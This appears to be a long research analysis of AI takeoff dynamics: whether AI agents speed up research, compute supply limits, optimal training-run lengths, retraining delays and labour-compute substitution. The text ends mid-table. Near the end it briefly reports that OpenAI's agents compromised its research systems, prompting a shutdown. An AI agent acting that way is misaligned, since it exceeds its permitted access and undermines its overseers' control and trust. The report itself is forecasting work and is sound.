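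Agents also fail often. The November instalment of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that they completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing code to run and serve models. OpenAI therefore gets much more help with some steps of research than with others, and the steps that agents do badly take up a growing share of researchers' time.

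OpenAI asked 101 research staff what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answers were 30% of their team's compute or, in a separate question, 40% of its headcount. If labour and compute have equal weight in research, as in Davidson and Houlden's simulation, losing 30% of the compute would reduce output by 16%, and losing 40% of the staff would reduce it by 23%. Someone who considers either loss an even trade for the agents must therefore believe that the agents raise output by about 20% to 30%.

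Progress in OpenAI's models has sped up by a similarly small amount. On OpenAI's version of the ECI, its best models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025, iXBT reports, compared with the 14 points a year that Epoch measures across the industry since late 2024. Research done with today's agents may take months to appear in a released model, so the full effect could be larger. But OpenAI says that overall progress will probably be slower than the growth in its measures of agent use, and that compute may become a more important limit as other limits disappear.

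### Capabilities rose while the largest known runs barely grew

Growth in the largest training runs appeared to stall in 2025, which provides a rough test of whether AI capabilities can improve without it. Published estimates of their compute rose little after Grok 3 and GPT-4.5 came out early that year, and GPT-5 probably took less compute than GPT-4.5.

Earlier GPT models each used about 100 times as much compute as the one before, but GPT-5 broke the pattern. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch explained that another hundredfold step would have required about 10^27 FLOP and at least 200,000 chips. OpenAI had about 500,000 chips in all and needed many of them for customers and experiments. Developers had also found cheaper ways to improve their models, including training them to reason.

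Capabilities kept rising anyway. Epoch AI finds that the highest ECI score has risen almost linearly since September 2024, by 14 points a year. OpenAI's o3 scored 147 in April 2025, and Epoch AI gives GPT-6 Astra a score of 166 in September 2026, also a rise of about 14 points a year.

This counts against the strictest claim about training compute, that capabilities stop rising when the largest pre-training runs stop growing. It does not show how fast software would improve on fixed compute. At 4.5 ECI points for each doubling of effective compute, a gain of 14 points a year requires effective compute to grow 8.6-fold a year. If training compute was flat, all of that growth came from software, which would be close to Ho's best guess of tenfold. If total training compute was still growing 4.5-fold a year, software needed to improve only 1.9-fold a year.

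People outside the companies can't tell which is closer to the truth, because the published estimates mostly cover pre-training. Models without reasoning training gained only 6 ECI points a year, so reasoning models account for much of the recent pace. Companies have mostly not published how much compute they used for these models' reinforcement learning.

Experiments may also have contributed. OpenAI's total compute roughly quadrupled in 2025, and about half of it went to research and training. Its researchers therefore probably had far more compute to find improvements, even though the largest pre-training runs did not grow. A developer with fixed total compute would not have had that advantage.

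The test also does not cover most of 2026, because the newest models have no public compute estimates. They could have used much more training compute than Grok 4. Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity of the largest single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. One site, built by Amazon for Anthropic, has computing capacity equivalent to about 700,000 H100s. If a developer used the whole site for 90 days at 40% of its theoretical speed, it could train a model with about 2 × 10^27 FLOP, four times as much as Grok 4.

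### What OpenAI's pre-training figures add

In November 2026, OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* disclosed the *log-perplexity* of the company's models after pre-training. Log-perplexity, another name for the loss, measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. OpenAI's recent models have scored below 0.8.

The improvement was uneven. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi points out that GPT-5.2 scored about the same as GPT-4 from almost three years earlier. Scores then improved sharply, starting with GPT-5.3. If the measure is sound, nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025, apart from the unusually large GPT-4.5, came from post-training.

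This supports the view that capabilities could rise in 2025 without larger pre-training runs. It also suggests that 2026 differed because pre-training was contributing again. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that OpenAI credits the change mainly to long-term research and investment in compute, and only partly to automation. The ECI's steady rise may therefore span a period when reasoning training drove progress and another when pre-training resumed.

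The curve has weaknesses. OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens after GPT-4, which may affect comparisons with older models, and it measured the loss on a small amount of text. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape comes from how the loss was measured. thezvi doubts this but does not rule it out. Even a perfect curve would not settle the main question, because either more compute or better methods can lower a model's loss.

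### Money, chips and power

Developers can probably keep increasing their compute for another year or two. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times as much as in 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) cites outside forecasts for OpenAI and Anthropic that suggest another year of roughly fourfold growth.

The two companies' compute can grow faster than the world's chip supply only if they take a larger share of it. Epoch AI estimates that they used 15% to 20% of the AI compute in operation at the end of 2025. If they started at 20% and quadrupled their compute every year while the total tripled, they would have about 80% within five years. Their growth would then have to slow to the pace of chip production unless production sped up.

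Investment in AI chips and data centres will approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of world output. Once the leading developers could no longer increase their share of the world's AI compute, this investment would have to more than double each year to keep their compute growing fourfold a year, even with better chips. Doubling it each year from $1 trillion in 2027 would bring it to $8 trillion in 2030, almost 8% of today's world output.

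Technology companies have so far paid for much of this from their profits. But Epoch AI's *AI data centers* finds that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. To keep increasing spending faster than their income grows, they would have to use savings, borrow or raise money from investors.

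Larger investments also take longer to produce usable compute, because each increase in size is limited by a slower part of the supply chain. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives these estimates.

| What the developer needs | Size of investment | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Its own chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
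| A new data centre | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| A very large data centre or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| A major upgrade to a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

Customers and researchers compete for the same chips. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. If that continues, developers will have to choose between serving customers, whose payments fund new data centres, and doing research.

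Compute would keep growing even if investment slowed. Suppose the world's stock of AI compute has just tripled in a year. If spending on chips then stays flat while chips become 30% more cost-effective each year, as they have historically, and no old chips wear out, the stock still grows by a factor of 1.9 in the next year and 1.6 in the year after. Slower growth is therefore much more likely than a freeze, unless governments or developers impose one.

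### What slower growth might cost

Whitfill and colleagues estimate how far such a slowdown would delay AI progress. They measure capabilities by METR's *time horizon*, the task-length measure that Tadepalli also used. They assume that it depends only on effective compute, and that software efficiency follows the research law with experiment compute as the only input:

Y = F(A × T)

Ȧ ∝ E^λ A^(1−β)

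Y is the time horizon and F is an unspecified function. With r equal to λ/β, as before, the two equations give

growth rate of Y = h × (growth rate of T + r × growth rate of E)

where h is the percentage by which the horizon lengthens when effective compute rises by 1%. If T and E both grow at the rate g, the horizon grows at h(1 + r)g. Halving the growth rate of compute therefore halves the growth rate of the horizon.

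This requires h to stay constant. Whitfill and colleagues infer that it did from 2019 to 2025, because OpenAI's compute and the time horizon of its models both grew at steady rates. They also compared small and large models within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Models in each family share the same methods but differ in compute. A single value of h, about 0.45, fitted both families fairly well across about four orders of magnitude of compute. At that value, doubling effective compute lengthens the horizon by 37%. The gains levelled off somewhat in the largest models, and they do not consider the test decisive.

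The forecast uses OpenAI's spending projections, reported by The Information in 2025, in which compute grows at about its historical rate until 2028 and then more slowly. With this slowdown, AI that completes month-long tasks half the time would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. AI that completes them 80% of the time would arrive seven years later than it would without the slowdown.

Longer tasks are delayed more because AI reaches the shorter ones before the slowdown begins. AI reaches a week-long horizon at 50% success only two years late. But when Whitfill and colleagues assume that h falls as compute grows, which they saw hints of in the largest models they tested, the delay for week-long tasks also rises to seven years.

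Whitfill and colleagues' strongest assumption is that research labour does not limit software progress. They acknowledge that this rules out a software intelligence explosion, so their forecast cannot count as evidence against one. In an appendix, they give labour a weight of two-thirds in research and let it grow 1.6-fold a year, in line with the growth of OpenAI's staff. Halving the growth rate of compute then slows the horizon's growth by about 45%, so ordinary hiring offsets little of the effect of slower compute growth.

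AI labour could make up for much more. The table shows the results of the appendix's equation for other growth rates, with compute that grows fourfold a year as the baseline. Halving that rate means compute doubles each year.

| Yearly growth in compute | Yearly growth in effective research labour | Growth rate of the time horizon, compared with the first row |
|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 1.6 times | 100% |
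| 2 times | 1.6 times | 57% |
| 2 times | 3 times | 76% |
| 2 times | 6.7 times | 100% |
| None | 3 times | 33% |
| None | 28 times | 100% |

On these figures, faster growth in research labour could probably offset a moderate slowdown in compute growth. Effective labour would have to grow nearly sevenfold a year, which is plausible while developers are still increasing the share of their compute that they give to agents. A freeze in compute would be much harder to offset. MacAskill and Moorhouse's 25-fold yearly growth in AI research effort is close to the figure in the last row, but it falls to about threefold if compute stops growing. The equation also favours labour, as Davidson and Houlden's formula does, because it assumes that enough labour can replace any amount of experiment compute.

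*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, notes that in Davidson's 2023 model and *GATE*, research depends on both compute and the share of tasks that AI can do. In such a forecast, if compute growth slows before AI can do much research, the slowdown also delays the automation that might have made up for the lost compute, whereas if it slows afterwards, AI labour can make up for part of the loss.

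METR took a similar middle position in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). It expected compute limits to slow the growth of time horizons somewhat, and more investment in algorithms to offset part of the slowdown. It also thought that AI would probably automate a substantial part of AI research once horizons reached tens of hours.

Recent data fit strict proportionality less well than the data up to 2025 did. The blog post *METR Time Horizons* reports that horizons grew about tenfold a year in 2024 and 2025, compared with about threefold before, while compute costs grew no faster than before. The post attributes the change to reinforcement learning, which developers could scale up quickly because it started as a tiny part of their training compute. Its best guess is that the boost fades in 2026 or 2027, when reinforcement learning has become a large expense. Two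 years at the faster rate would still leave horizons about ten times longer than on the old trend, so a new method can bring progress forward by about two years without faster growth in compute.

### Whether AI could speed up its own supply of chips

AI might also loosen the limits on compute by generating revenue to fund more chips and by helping to design better ones. Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek study this kind of feedback in a 2026 working paper for the National Bureau of Economic Research. Cunningham and colleagues, who build on the paper, describe it as a general theory of growth in which progress in one technology helps research in others and economic output feeds back into research.

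Feedback loops that are each too weak to sustain acceleration can sustain it together, because their strengths add up. A software loop with a strength of 0.47 would eventually raise the pace of progress 1.9-fold, the speed-up that METR measured at Anthropic. If revenue and better chips added another 0.2, the pace would settle at 1 / (1 − 0.67), or three times the original. If they added 0.53 instead, the total strength would reach 1, the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration. These values only illustrate the mechanism, and the sum ignores delays in both loops.

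Rising revenue can let a company expand its compute very quickly. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and Epoch AI cites reports that Anthropic's compute spending would double from about $3 billion in that quarter to about $6 billion in the next.

But developers spent some of that money on other developers' existing chips. Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for xAI's Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2, which gives Anthropic more compute but doesn't increase the world's supply of chips. The hourly price of using an AI chip also rose by about 30% in 2026, so each dollar of revenue bought less compute. For the industry as a whole, the loop requires new data centres and eventually new chip factories, which take years to build.

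Better chip design would help more gradually than better software. If investment grows 70% a year and chips become 30% more cost-effective each year, the computing power that developers can buy grows about 2.2-fold a year. If AI doubled the rate of improvement in chips, that growth would rise to about 2.9-fold. But the gain would apply only to chips not yet made, whereas software improvements can often run on existing chips. AI-driven chip improvements therefore matter more to a takeoff lasting several years than to one lasting several months.

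### The figures that would settle the comparison

The missing training-compute figures for models since 2024 would help most here too, provided they included post-training. OpenAI could add its figures to the perplexity curve it has already published. If the sharp improvement in 2026 came with a similar rise in training compute, better methods would explain little of it, but if compute barely rose, OpenAI's researchers or their agents must have found large software gains.

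OpenAI could also publish how much compute it uses for coding inference, not just the share, and how much it uses for experiments over the same months. Those two series would show whether agents are adding to OpenAI's research or displacing experiments.

On 20 July 2026, OpenAI temporarily shut down part of its training infrastructure after finding that its agents had compromised its research systems, and compute for reinforcement learning fell sharply. When OpenAI restricted work on GPT-6 Astra in August, compute for that class of model fell by 59% in a week, but the total hardly changed because researchers moved most of the freed capacity to other models. If OpenAI disclosed how quickly its models improved before, during and after those weeks, outsiders could use the two events as a small natural experiment, comparing the effect of losing training compute with the effect of moving it between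 models. They would need to allow for delayed effects and for staff who switched to safety work, but the comparison would be direct evidence of what happens when a developer with thousands of AI agents suddenly has less compute for training.

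## Whether the length and cost of training runs slow progress

Even with plenty of chips, a developer that finds a better training method has to wait for a run to finish before it has a better model. Leading models take about three months to train. If software efficiency triples each year, software becomes about 1.3 times as efficient during a run. If AI researchers made software progress ten times faster, software would become almost 16 times as efficient over the same three months, and the new model would be badly out of date before anyone used it. How much this slows a takeoff depends on how far developers can shorten their runs and how much they can improve an AI system between runs.

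### How long runs last

Training runs have been getting longer. Using data on 38 models, Epoch AI finds that the training time of leading language models has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. It estimates that OpenAI's run for GPT-4.5 in 2024 took between 90 and 165 days.

Longer runs do more training on the same chips, and they account for part of the growth in training compute. According to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*, the training compute of frontier models has grown 4.8-fold a year since 2020, but would have grown only 3.2-fold a year if every run had lasted equally long. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth to longer runs, though the share calculated from these two rates on a logarithmic scale is nearer a quarter. Once runs stop getting longer, developers will have to add chips faster to keep training compute growing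 at the same rate. They can build larger clusters or spread a run across several, as Google did for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

### The best length for a run

A run that starts later can use better methods, so at some point waiting is worth more than extra training time. Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, worked out where that point lies. Their reasoning is easiest to follow with software alone. Suppose a developer has a fixed stock of chips and wants the best possible model by a date d. It starts training at a date s and keeps the same methods until the end. If software efficiency grows at a constant rate g, the effective compute of the finished run is proportional to

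e^(gs) × (d − s)

The exponential is the efficiency of the methods available at the start, and d − s is the length of the run. Waiting a little longer raises the exponential at the proportional rate g and shrinks the run at the proportional rate 1/(d − s). The gain from waiting exactly cancels the loss when

d − s = 1/g

If software improves threefold a year, its growth rate g is ln 3, or 1.10, and the best length for a training run is about 11 months. At ten times that growth rate, the best length is about 1.1 months. The table compares these lengths with a three-month run. Its middle row uses Ho's best guess for current software progress.

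| Software progress | Best length | Software gain during a three-month run | Effective compute of a three-month run, compared with the best length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times a year | 10.9 months | 1.3 times | 57% |
| 10 times a year | 5.2 months | 1.8 times | 88% |
| Ten times the growth rate in the first row | 1.1 months | 16 times | 48% |

A developer loses little progress by getting the length of a training run somewhat wrong. In the last row, a developer that stuck to three-month runs would lose about half its effective compute, but software would be improving so quickly that this amounts to only three and a half weeks of progress. But at that pace, an 11-month run would have about 800 times less effective compute than a 33-day run.

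If a training run has the best length, software improves by a factor of e, or about 2.7, during the run, whatever the value of g. A developer that shortens its runs as research speeds up therefore finishes each one with methods about 2.7 times less efficient than the best it knows by then. This penalty would keep growing only if the developer could not shorten its runs.

Sevilla and colleagues calculated that the best length for a training run would be 3.6 years if chips became more cost-effective at their historical rate and nothing else changed. Accounting for software progress shortened this to 1.2 years, and adding growing budgets shortened it to 6.5 months. Their figure for software progress, about 1.7-fold a year, came from computer vision and now looks low. Epoch AI later repeated the calculation with threefold software progress and newer data on chips, but left out growing budgets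 because developers can add new chips during a run. It found a best length of 8.6 months, with a range of 6.1 to 14.2, and on current trends runs will get that long around May 2027. With Ho's tenfold rate of software progress instead, the same formula gives 4.6 months, so runs may already be close to the limit.

Several things left out of the formula favour even shorter runs. Developers cannot predict progress exactly, so tying up chips for a year is risky. A developer that rents chips can wait and then train briefly on many more of them. Hardware failures also interrupt long runs. When Meta trained its OPT language model on a cluster of 128 machines, failures kept it from training for more than a day or two at a time. Few developers have a fixed deadline, but Sevilla and colleagues answer that many developers start runs at different times, so the largest new model in any given quarter will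 come from one that happened to train for close to the best length. The formula is therefore a better guide to the longest runs worth doing than to how developers choose the length of their runs.

### Retraining when progress speeds up gradually

Tom Davidson's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025) examines how the time needed to train new models would affect a software intelligence explosion. It is a rough research note, and Davidson calls its conclusions tentative.

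He starts from his estimate that software has to double about five times before the pace of software progress doubles. In that estimate, every discovery immediately improves the AI researchers. With retraining, each round of progress has two steps. Researchers find better methods, and then the developer trains a model with them. To double the overall pace, both steps have to take half as long.

After five doublings of software efficiency, the AI researchers are good enough to halve the time the research step takes. The developer then uses a sixth doubling, which would normally go toward a more capable model, to train a model of the same ability with half the compute. This halves the training time on the same chips. The pace of progress therefore doubles after six doublings of efficiency rather than five.

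Davidson summarises this as the acceleration taking about 20% longer. The earlier example, in which the first doubling takes a month, gives almost the same answer. If the pace doubles after every five doublings of efficiency, efficiency would become infinite after 7.7 months. If it takes six doublings instead, that would happen after 9.2 months, or 19% later.

Retraining adds only one doubling to however many the acceleration would otherwise need, so it cannot turn an acceleration into a slowdown. It makes the most difference to the fastest scenarios. Davidson thinks the number without retraining could be as low as two or higher than ten. By the same arithmetic, the explosion would take 42% longer if the number rose from two to three, but only 10% longer if it rose from ten to eleven. In an extreme case where software had to double only once, it would take 71% longer.

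Halving the length of a training run could take more than one extra doubling of software efficiency if software gains depend on larger runs, because halving the compute would then also make the methods less efficient. The comparison of Transformers with LSTMs implies an exponent of 1.4, at which halving the length of a run would take 1.4 doublings.

### Retraining after sudden automation

Davidson also built two spreadsheets that give a much larger delay. Both start just after a developer trains the first AI that can do all AI research, in a 100-day run using 10^29 FLOP. Software initially doubles about once a month, roughly ten times as fast as today. The developer then repurposes the compute from that run.

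In the spreadsheet without retraining, all of this compute goes to finding better algorithms, and each discovery immediately makes the AI researchers more productive. In the spreadsheet with retraining, half goes to algorithms and half to further training. The further training adds to the AI's earlier training, and each new FLOP contributes more as algorithms improve.

The AI barely improves at first because the new training adds little to the 100 days' worth it already has. Its total effective training is 1.6 times the original amount after 60 days, 2.5 times after 100 days and 13 times after 200. (The note's text gives faster growth than its table, with a 100-fold rise after 200 days.) Growth later speeds up sharply because better training makes the AI a better researcher, which makes the next training more effective.

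Forethought reports how long each spreadsheet takes to reach infinite software efficiency, and repeats the exercise with an initial run of 30 days.

| Software doublings needed to double the pace | Without retraining | With retraining, first run of 100 days | With retraining, first run of 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 27 months | 16 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 16 months | 10 months |
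| 2 | 3 months | 10 months | Not reported |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 4.6 months | 3.2 months |

The initial pace also differs between rows, so the faster cases have two advantages. In the bottom row, software initially doubles every two weeks.

Retraining roughly triples the duration of the explosion with 100-day runs and doubles it with 30-day runs. In Davidson's main example, the row with three doublings, five months becomes 16 months with 100-day runs or 10 with 30-day runs. His central estimate of five doublings is slower than any case in the table. He concludes that an explosion is unlikely to finish within ten months unless training runs have already shrunk to a month or less, or developers can make large gains without new runs.

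Davidson says the delay is 20% in one analysis and 200% in the other because the two start from different places. In the gradual analysis, developers have been shortening their training runs all along, so each run is already short by the time software improves ten times as fast as today. In the spreadsheets, AI takes over research so suddenly that the developer still has a model built for the old pace.

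The best-length formula helps indicate which starting point is more realistic. When progress is ten times as fast as a threefold yearly rate, the best run lasts 33 days, close to the 30 days in the last column. A developer that expected the acceleration would have good reason to have shortened its runs to about that length already. One caught by surprise would start nearer 100 days but could shorten its next run.

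Much of the remaining gap comes from how the spreadsheets divide compute. The version with retraining does only half as much research from the first day. Halving the rate of research would stretch five months to about ten even if training took no time. So in the 100-day case, the slow start of training explains only about six of the 11 extra months. In the 30-day case, the loss of research compute is large enough to account for the whole delay.

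Some simplifications may instead make the spreadsheet understate the delay from training runs. For example, it lets a developer keep adding training to an existing AI, whereas a new design as fundamental as the Transformer would have to be trained from scratch. Davidson mentions that Ege Erdil, then at Epoch AI, made a version that includes retraining from scratch.

### Overlapping research and training

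The gradual analysis treats research and training as consecutive steps. Davidson points out that in practice researchers keep working while a run is under way. A three-month run therefore sets research back by whatever the researchers would have gained from having the new model sooner, not by three months.

If training runs follow one another without a break, a model's training methods are one run old when its run ends and two runs old when its successor replaces it. If each run has the best length, the AI researchers at work were always trained with methods between 2.7 and 7.4 times less efficient than the newest ones. A developer could keep the researchers busy by staggering its runs so that one finished every week, but with a fixed stock of chips each run would get fewer chips, so the developer would still face a trade-off between large runs and recent methods.

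The spreadsheets' assumption that software can improve without limit affects the length of an explosion less than it may seem to. If the pace of progress doubles with every three doublings of software efficiency, each doubling of efficiency takes 21% less time than the one before. The first ten doublings, which make software about 1,000 times as efficient, take 90% of the total time. An explosion that stopped at a realistic limit would therefore take only slightly less time than one with no limit.

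But the final stretch requires the AI to absorb new discoveries in days, then hours, then seconds. If a useful run has some minimum length, however short, efficiency stays finite, because the AI researchers improve only when a run finishes. Each generation could still bring a larger improvement than the one before. The minimum length would matter most in the fastest scenarios, which retraining already slows the most.

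### How short a run can be

Chips can share the work of training, but only up to a point. A model processes a *batch* of text, adjusts its parameters, and uses the adjusted parameters on the next batch, so each step must finish before the next can begin. Within each step, the text must also pass through the network's layers in order. More chips help by dividing up the batch and the calculations inside each layer.

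Larger batches allow more chips to work at once, with diminishing returns. Each adjustment uses the batch to estimate how the parameters should change, and beyond a certain *critical batch size* a more precise estimate hardly helps. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), the paper that contained Kaplan's recipe, uses this relationship:

(steps / minimum steps − 1) × (data / minimum data − 1) = 1

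At the critical batch size, a run takes twice the minimum number of steps and uses twice the minimum data. A larger batch can cut the number of steps by a quarter, but the run then needs 50% more data and so 50% more compute. No increase in batch size can cut the steps by more than half.

*How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?* (2024) found that the critical batch size grows mainly with the amount of training data and hardly at all with the size of the model. As developers moved to larger data sets, they could therefore use more chips without wasting compute. A developer that shortened its runs on a fixed stock of chips would process less data in each run, which would reduce the number of chips it could use without wasting compute.

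Estimates of the shortest possible run have changed with the hardware. *Layered gradient accumulation and modular pipeline parallelism* (2021) estimated that a model with a trillion parameters takes at least about two weeks to train, and found that this minimum rises faster than the size of the model. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, instead fixed the duration at three months and asked how large a run could be. Chips such as the H100, joined by ordinary connections, begin to spend much of their time waiting for data in runs above about 10^28 FLOP. Specialised high-speed connections raise this threshold to about 10^30 FLOP. At about 10^31 FLOP, the unavoidable delay in sending each signal makes a three-month run impossible.

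Davidson's spreadsheets begin with a 100-day run of 10^29 FLOP, which is above the lowest of these limits. That run would need about 29 million H100s working at 40% of their theoretical speed, so the developer would need the specialised connections from the start.

As a rough extrapolation, signal delays would begin to waste chip time once training runs were shortened to about ten days, and would rule out runs of less than about one day. This assumes that the developer keeps the same chips, batch size and number of layers, and shrinks the model and the data by the same factor, as Chinchilla's recipe requires. A run one-tenth as long then uses a tenth of the compute and processes about a third as much data, in about a third as many steps. Each step therefore has to run about three times as fast.

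This leaves plenty of room for month-long runs but not for the last stages of an explosion. The true minimum could be longer because smaller data sets favour smaller batches, or shorter because smaller models can have fewer layers. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph suggest raising the limits with larger batches and with wider models that have fewer layers, but warn that both may be hard to achieve. They expect better connections between chips to allow runs at most about 100 times larger. Automated researchers would have a strong incentive to work on these problems, and a method that parallelised better would be valuable even if it used compute somewhat less efficiently.

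### Improvements that need no new run

An AI system can improve a good deal while its successor is in training. Davidson's examples include better prompts, better tools, programs that let a model work through long tasks, and *quantisation*, which stores a model's parameters with fewer bits so that it costs less to run. He is less confident about including *fine-tuning*, a short period of extra training on an existing model. Both of his analyses leave out how much these gains might speed up progress for a developer that also retrains. He thinks that if the gains were large enough, a very fast takeoff might not require retraining from scratch.

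Anthropic informally estimates that better fine-tuning, prompting and tools add another factor of three each year. If automated research made these improvements ten times faster, they would add a factor of 2.7 during a 33-day run and 16 during a three-month run. These gains would be as large as those the developer would miss by not using its newest training methods. But the estimate comes from years in which developers regularly had new and better models to work on, and nobody knows whether the same pace could continue on a single model.

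OpenAI's perplexity figures are better evidence that these gains can last. If the figures are reliable, post-training drove most of the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025, so an AI system can make years' worth of progress without a better pre-trained model.

That still does not show that it can do so without long training runs. OpenAI trained several new models in those years, and reinforcement learning also requires substantial runs. These runs have a different minimum length, because the model has to attempt a task before it can learn from the result. If the task is a research project that takes an AI two days, more chips will let it attempt thousands of projects at once, but it will still have to wait two days before it can learn from any of them.

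Improvements in inference efficiency have firmer limits. If a model stores each parameter in 16 bits, quantisation could reduce its memory use by at most a factor of 16, to one bit per parameter, and most models would lose accuracy well before that point. Better scheduling can at most bring chips up to their theoretical speed. Such improvements could multiply the number of AI researchers severalfold soon after automation, which matters a great deal in the first months, but they would not continue at the same rate.

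The two kinds of progress also help each other. If training runs last a month, improvements to prompts, tools and fine-tuning have to sustain progress for only a month before a new model gives researchers more gains to find. In the sudden case, they would have to sustain it for over three months before the first new model arrives. Davidson's ten-month minimum is therefore least reliable for a developer with a large backlog of these improvements when automation begins.

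### What runs cost

A final training run is expensive in absolute terms. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s, at a rental price of $1.50 to $3 per chip per hour. The midpoints of these ranges, and of the range for the run's duration, give a cost of about $480 million. The low ends give $130 million, and the high ends give $1.2 billion.

OpenAI spent far more on research than on the final training runs of the models it released. Press reports put its 2024 spending at $3 billion for training compute, plus $1 billion a year for research compute whose cost it was spreading over several years. Epoch AI assumes two years, which makes the research compute $2 billion and the total about $5 billion. The final runs of all the models OpenAI released account for roughly a tenth of that. This share is approximate because the total comes from documents prepared for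 investors before the year ended.

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, checked whether this was true only of OpenAI. Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Denain and Wu estimated the cost of each company's final runs from the compute used, the likely efficiency of the chips and their rental price.

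| Company | Spending period | Research compute spending | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

MiniMax's figure depends heavily on the training cost of one video model, Hailuo 02, which could have been anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the company's share would be about 12%, though that calculation excludes their final runs while still counting the research that led to them. Denain and Wu had reason to expect higher shares at companies behind the frontier, which can copy what works and skip some experiments. MiniMax's share fits that expectation, but Z.ai's does not.

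The shares measure spending, not FLOP. Chips stand idle more often during experiments, when jobs fail or researchers stop to fix errors, so final runs probably account for a larger share of FLOP than of spending. Comparable figures for other frontier developers are scarce. Epoch AI cites a report that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training its models, compared with total expenses of about $9.7 billion in 2025, but the training figure does not separate final runs from the rest.

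If final training runs use only a tenth of research compute, a developer can train new models more often with little loss of research effort. Suppose it doubles that share to 20%, so that it can train new models twice as often, and takes the difference from experiments. Experiment compute then falls by 11%, and research effort falls by about 6% if labour and experiments are weighted equally, as in Davidson and Houlden's simulation.

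It also suggests that the spreadsheets overstate how much compute retraining takes. They take half of the compute away from research because they count only the compute that produced the last model. If a developer gave up only a tenth of its research compute, a five-month explosion would take about 5.6 months, not counting any delay from training itself. As software improved, training a model of a given ability would take less and less compute.

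The expense of a long run matters more because the run may fail. Sholto Douglas, who works on reinforcement learning at Anthropic, said on a podcast quoted by Transformer that developers run experiments first because they want to be sure of their method before committing to a large run. If the method is wrong, the developer loses months as well as money. Shorter runs reduce both losses, so developers could try riskier ideas. But they would still need enough experiments to choose between those ideas, and experiments take up most of the compute.

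### Run lengths as evidence

If software progress speeds up and developers can parallelise training well enough, runs should get shorter. METR found that Anthropic was improving its AI 1.9 times as fast as before. If training compute kept growing at its old rate, that implies software progress was about 3.1 times as fast. The best length for a run would then fall from 11 months to about 3.5 months. Most runs were already about that short, so a three-month run at Anthropic today would be consistent with either the old pace of software progress or the faster one.

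Frontier training runs of a month or less would be much more informative, if the new models were still clearly better than the old ones. They would show that developers can shorten training before AI takes over all of the research, as Davidson's gradual analysis requires. If AI systems were doing most of a company's research while its training runs still took three months or more, the spreadsheets would be the better guide, and retraining might double or triple the length of an explosion.

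Completion dates alone are not enough to determine how long training runs took. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026, which could mean three short runs or three long ones that overlapped. To distinguish these cases, developers would have to disclose when each run started, how many chips it used, and whether it began from scratch or continued from an earlier model. The chip count is essential because a developer can shorten a run by buying more chips.

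The date when the company's researchers began using each model would also help. With these records, an outsider could measure how long a new training method takes to reach the AI systems that do the research. In Davidson's gradual analysis, this delay halves each time the pace of progress doubles. If the delay stopped falling while software progress kept speeding up, training time would have become a real constraint.

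## Whether more researchers can make up for fewer experiments

If AI takes over research while the stock of chips stays fixed, the number of researchers could grow a thousandfold with hardly any increase in the number of experiments. Davidson and Houlden's simulation assumed that enough labour can make up for any shortage of experiments. A more general formula drops this assumption, and some versions of it put a limit on the speed of progress.

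### A formula with a ceiling

The *constant-elasticity production function* combines research labour and experiment compute:

R = [½ L^ρ + ½ E^ρ]^(1/ρ)

R is research effort, E is experiment compute, and L here covers all cognitive labour, human or AI. All three equal 1 today. The exponent ρ (rho) sets how easily one input replaces the other, and the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), is 1/(1 − ρ). The inputs are *substitutes* when ρ is above zero and *complements* when it is below zero, in which case the scarcer one limits output. When ρ is zero, the formula becomes the one Davidson and Houlden used, in which research effort is the square root of L × E.

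Tom Davidson applies the formula to AI research in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), with ρ = −0.2 as his main example. Suppose labour grows tenfold and experiment compute stays the same. L^ρ is then 10^−0.2, or 0.63. The average of 0.63 and 1 is 0.815, and 0.815^−5 is 2.8, so ten times the labour gives 2.8 times the research effort. A hundred times the labour gives 6 times the effort. As labour grows without limit, L^ρ shrinks to zero and the average to one half, so research effort can never exceed 2^5, or 32, times its starting level.

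| ρ | σ | 10 times the labour | 100 times | 1,000 times | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
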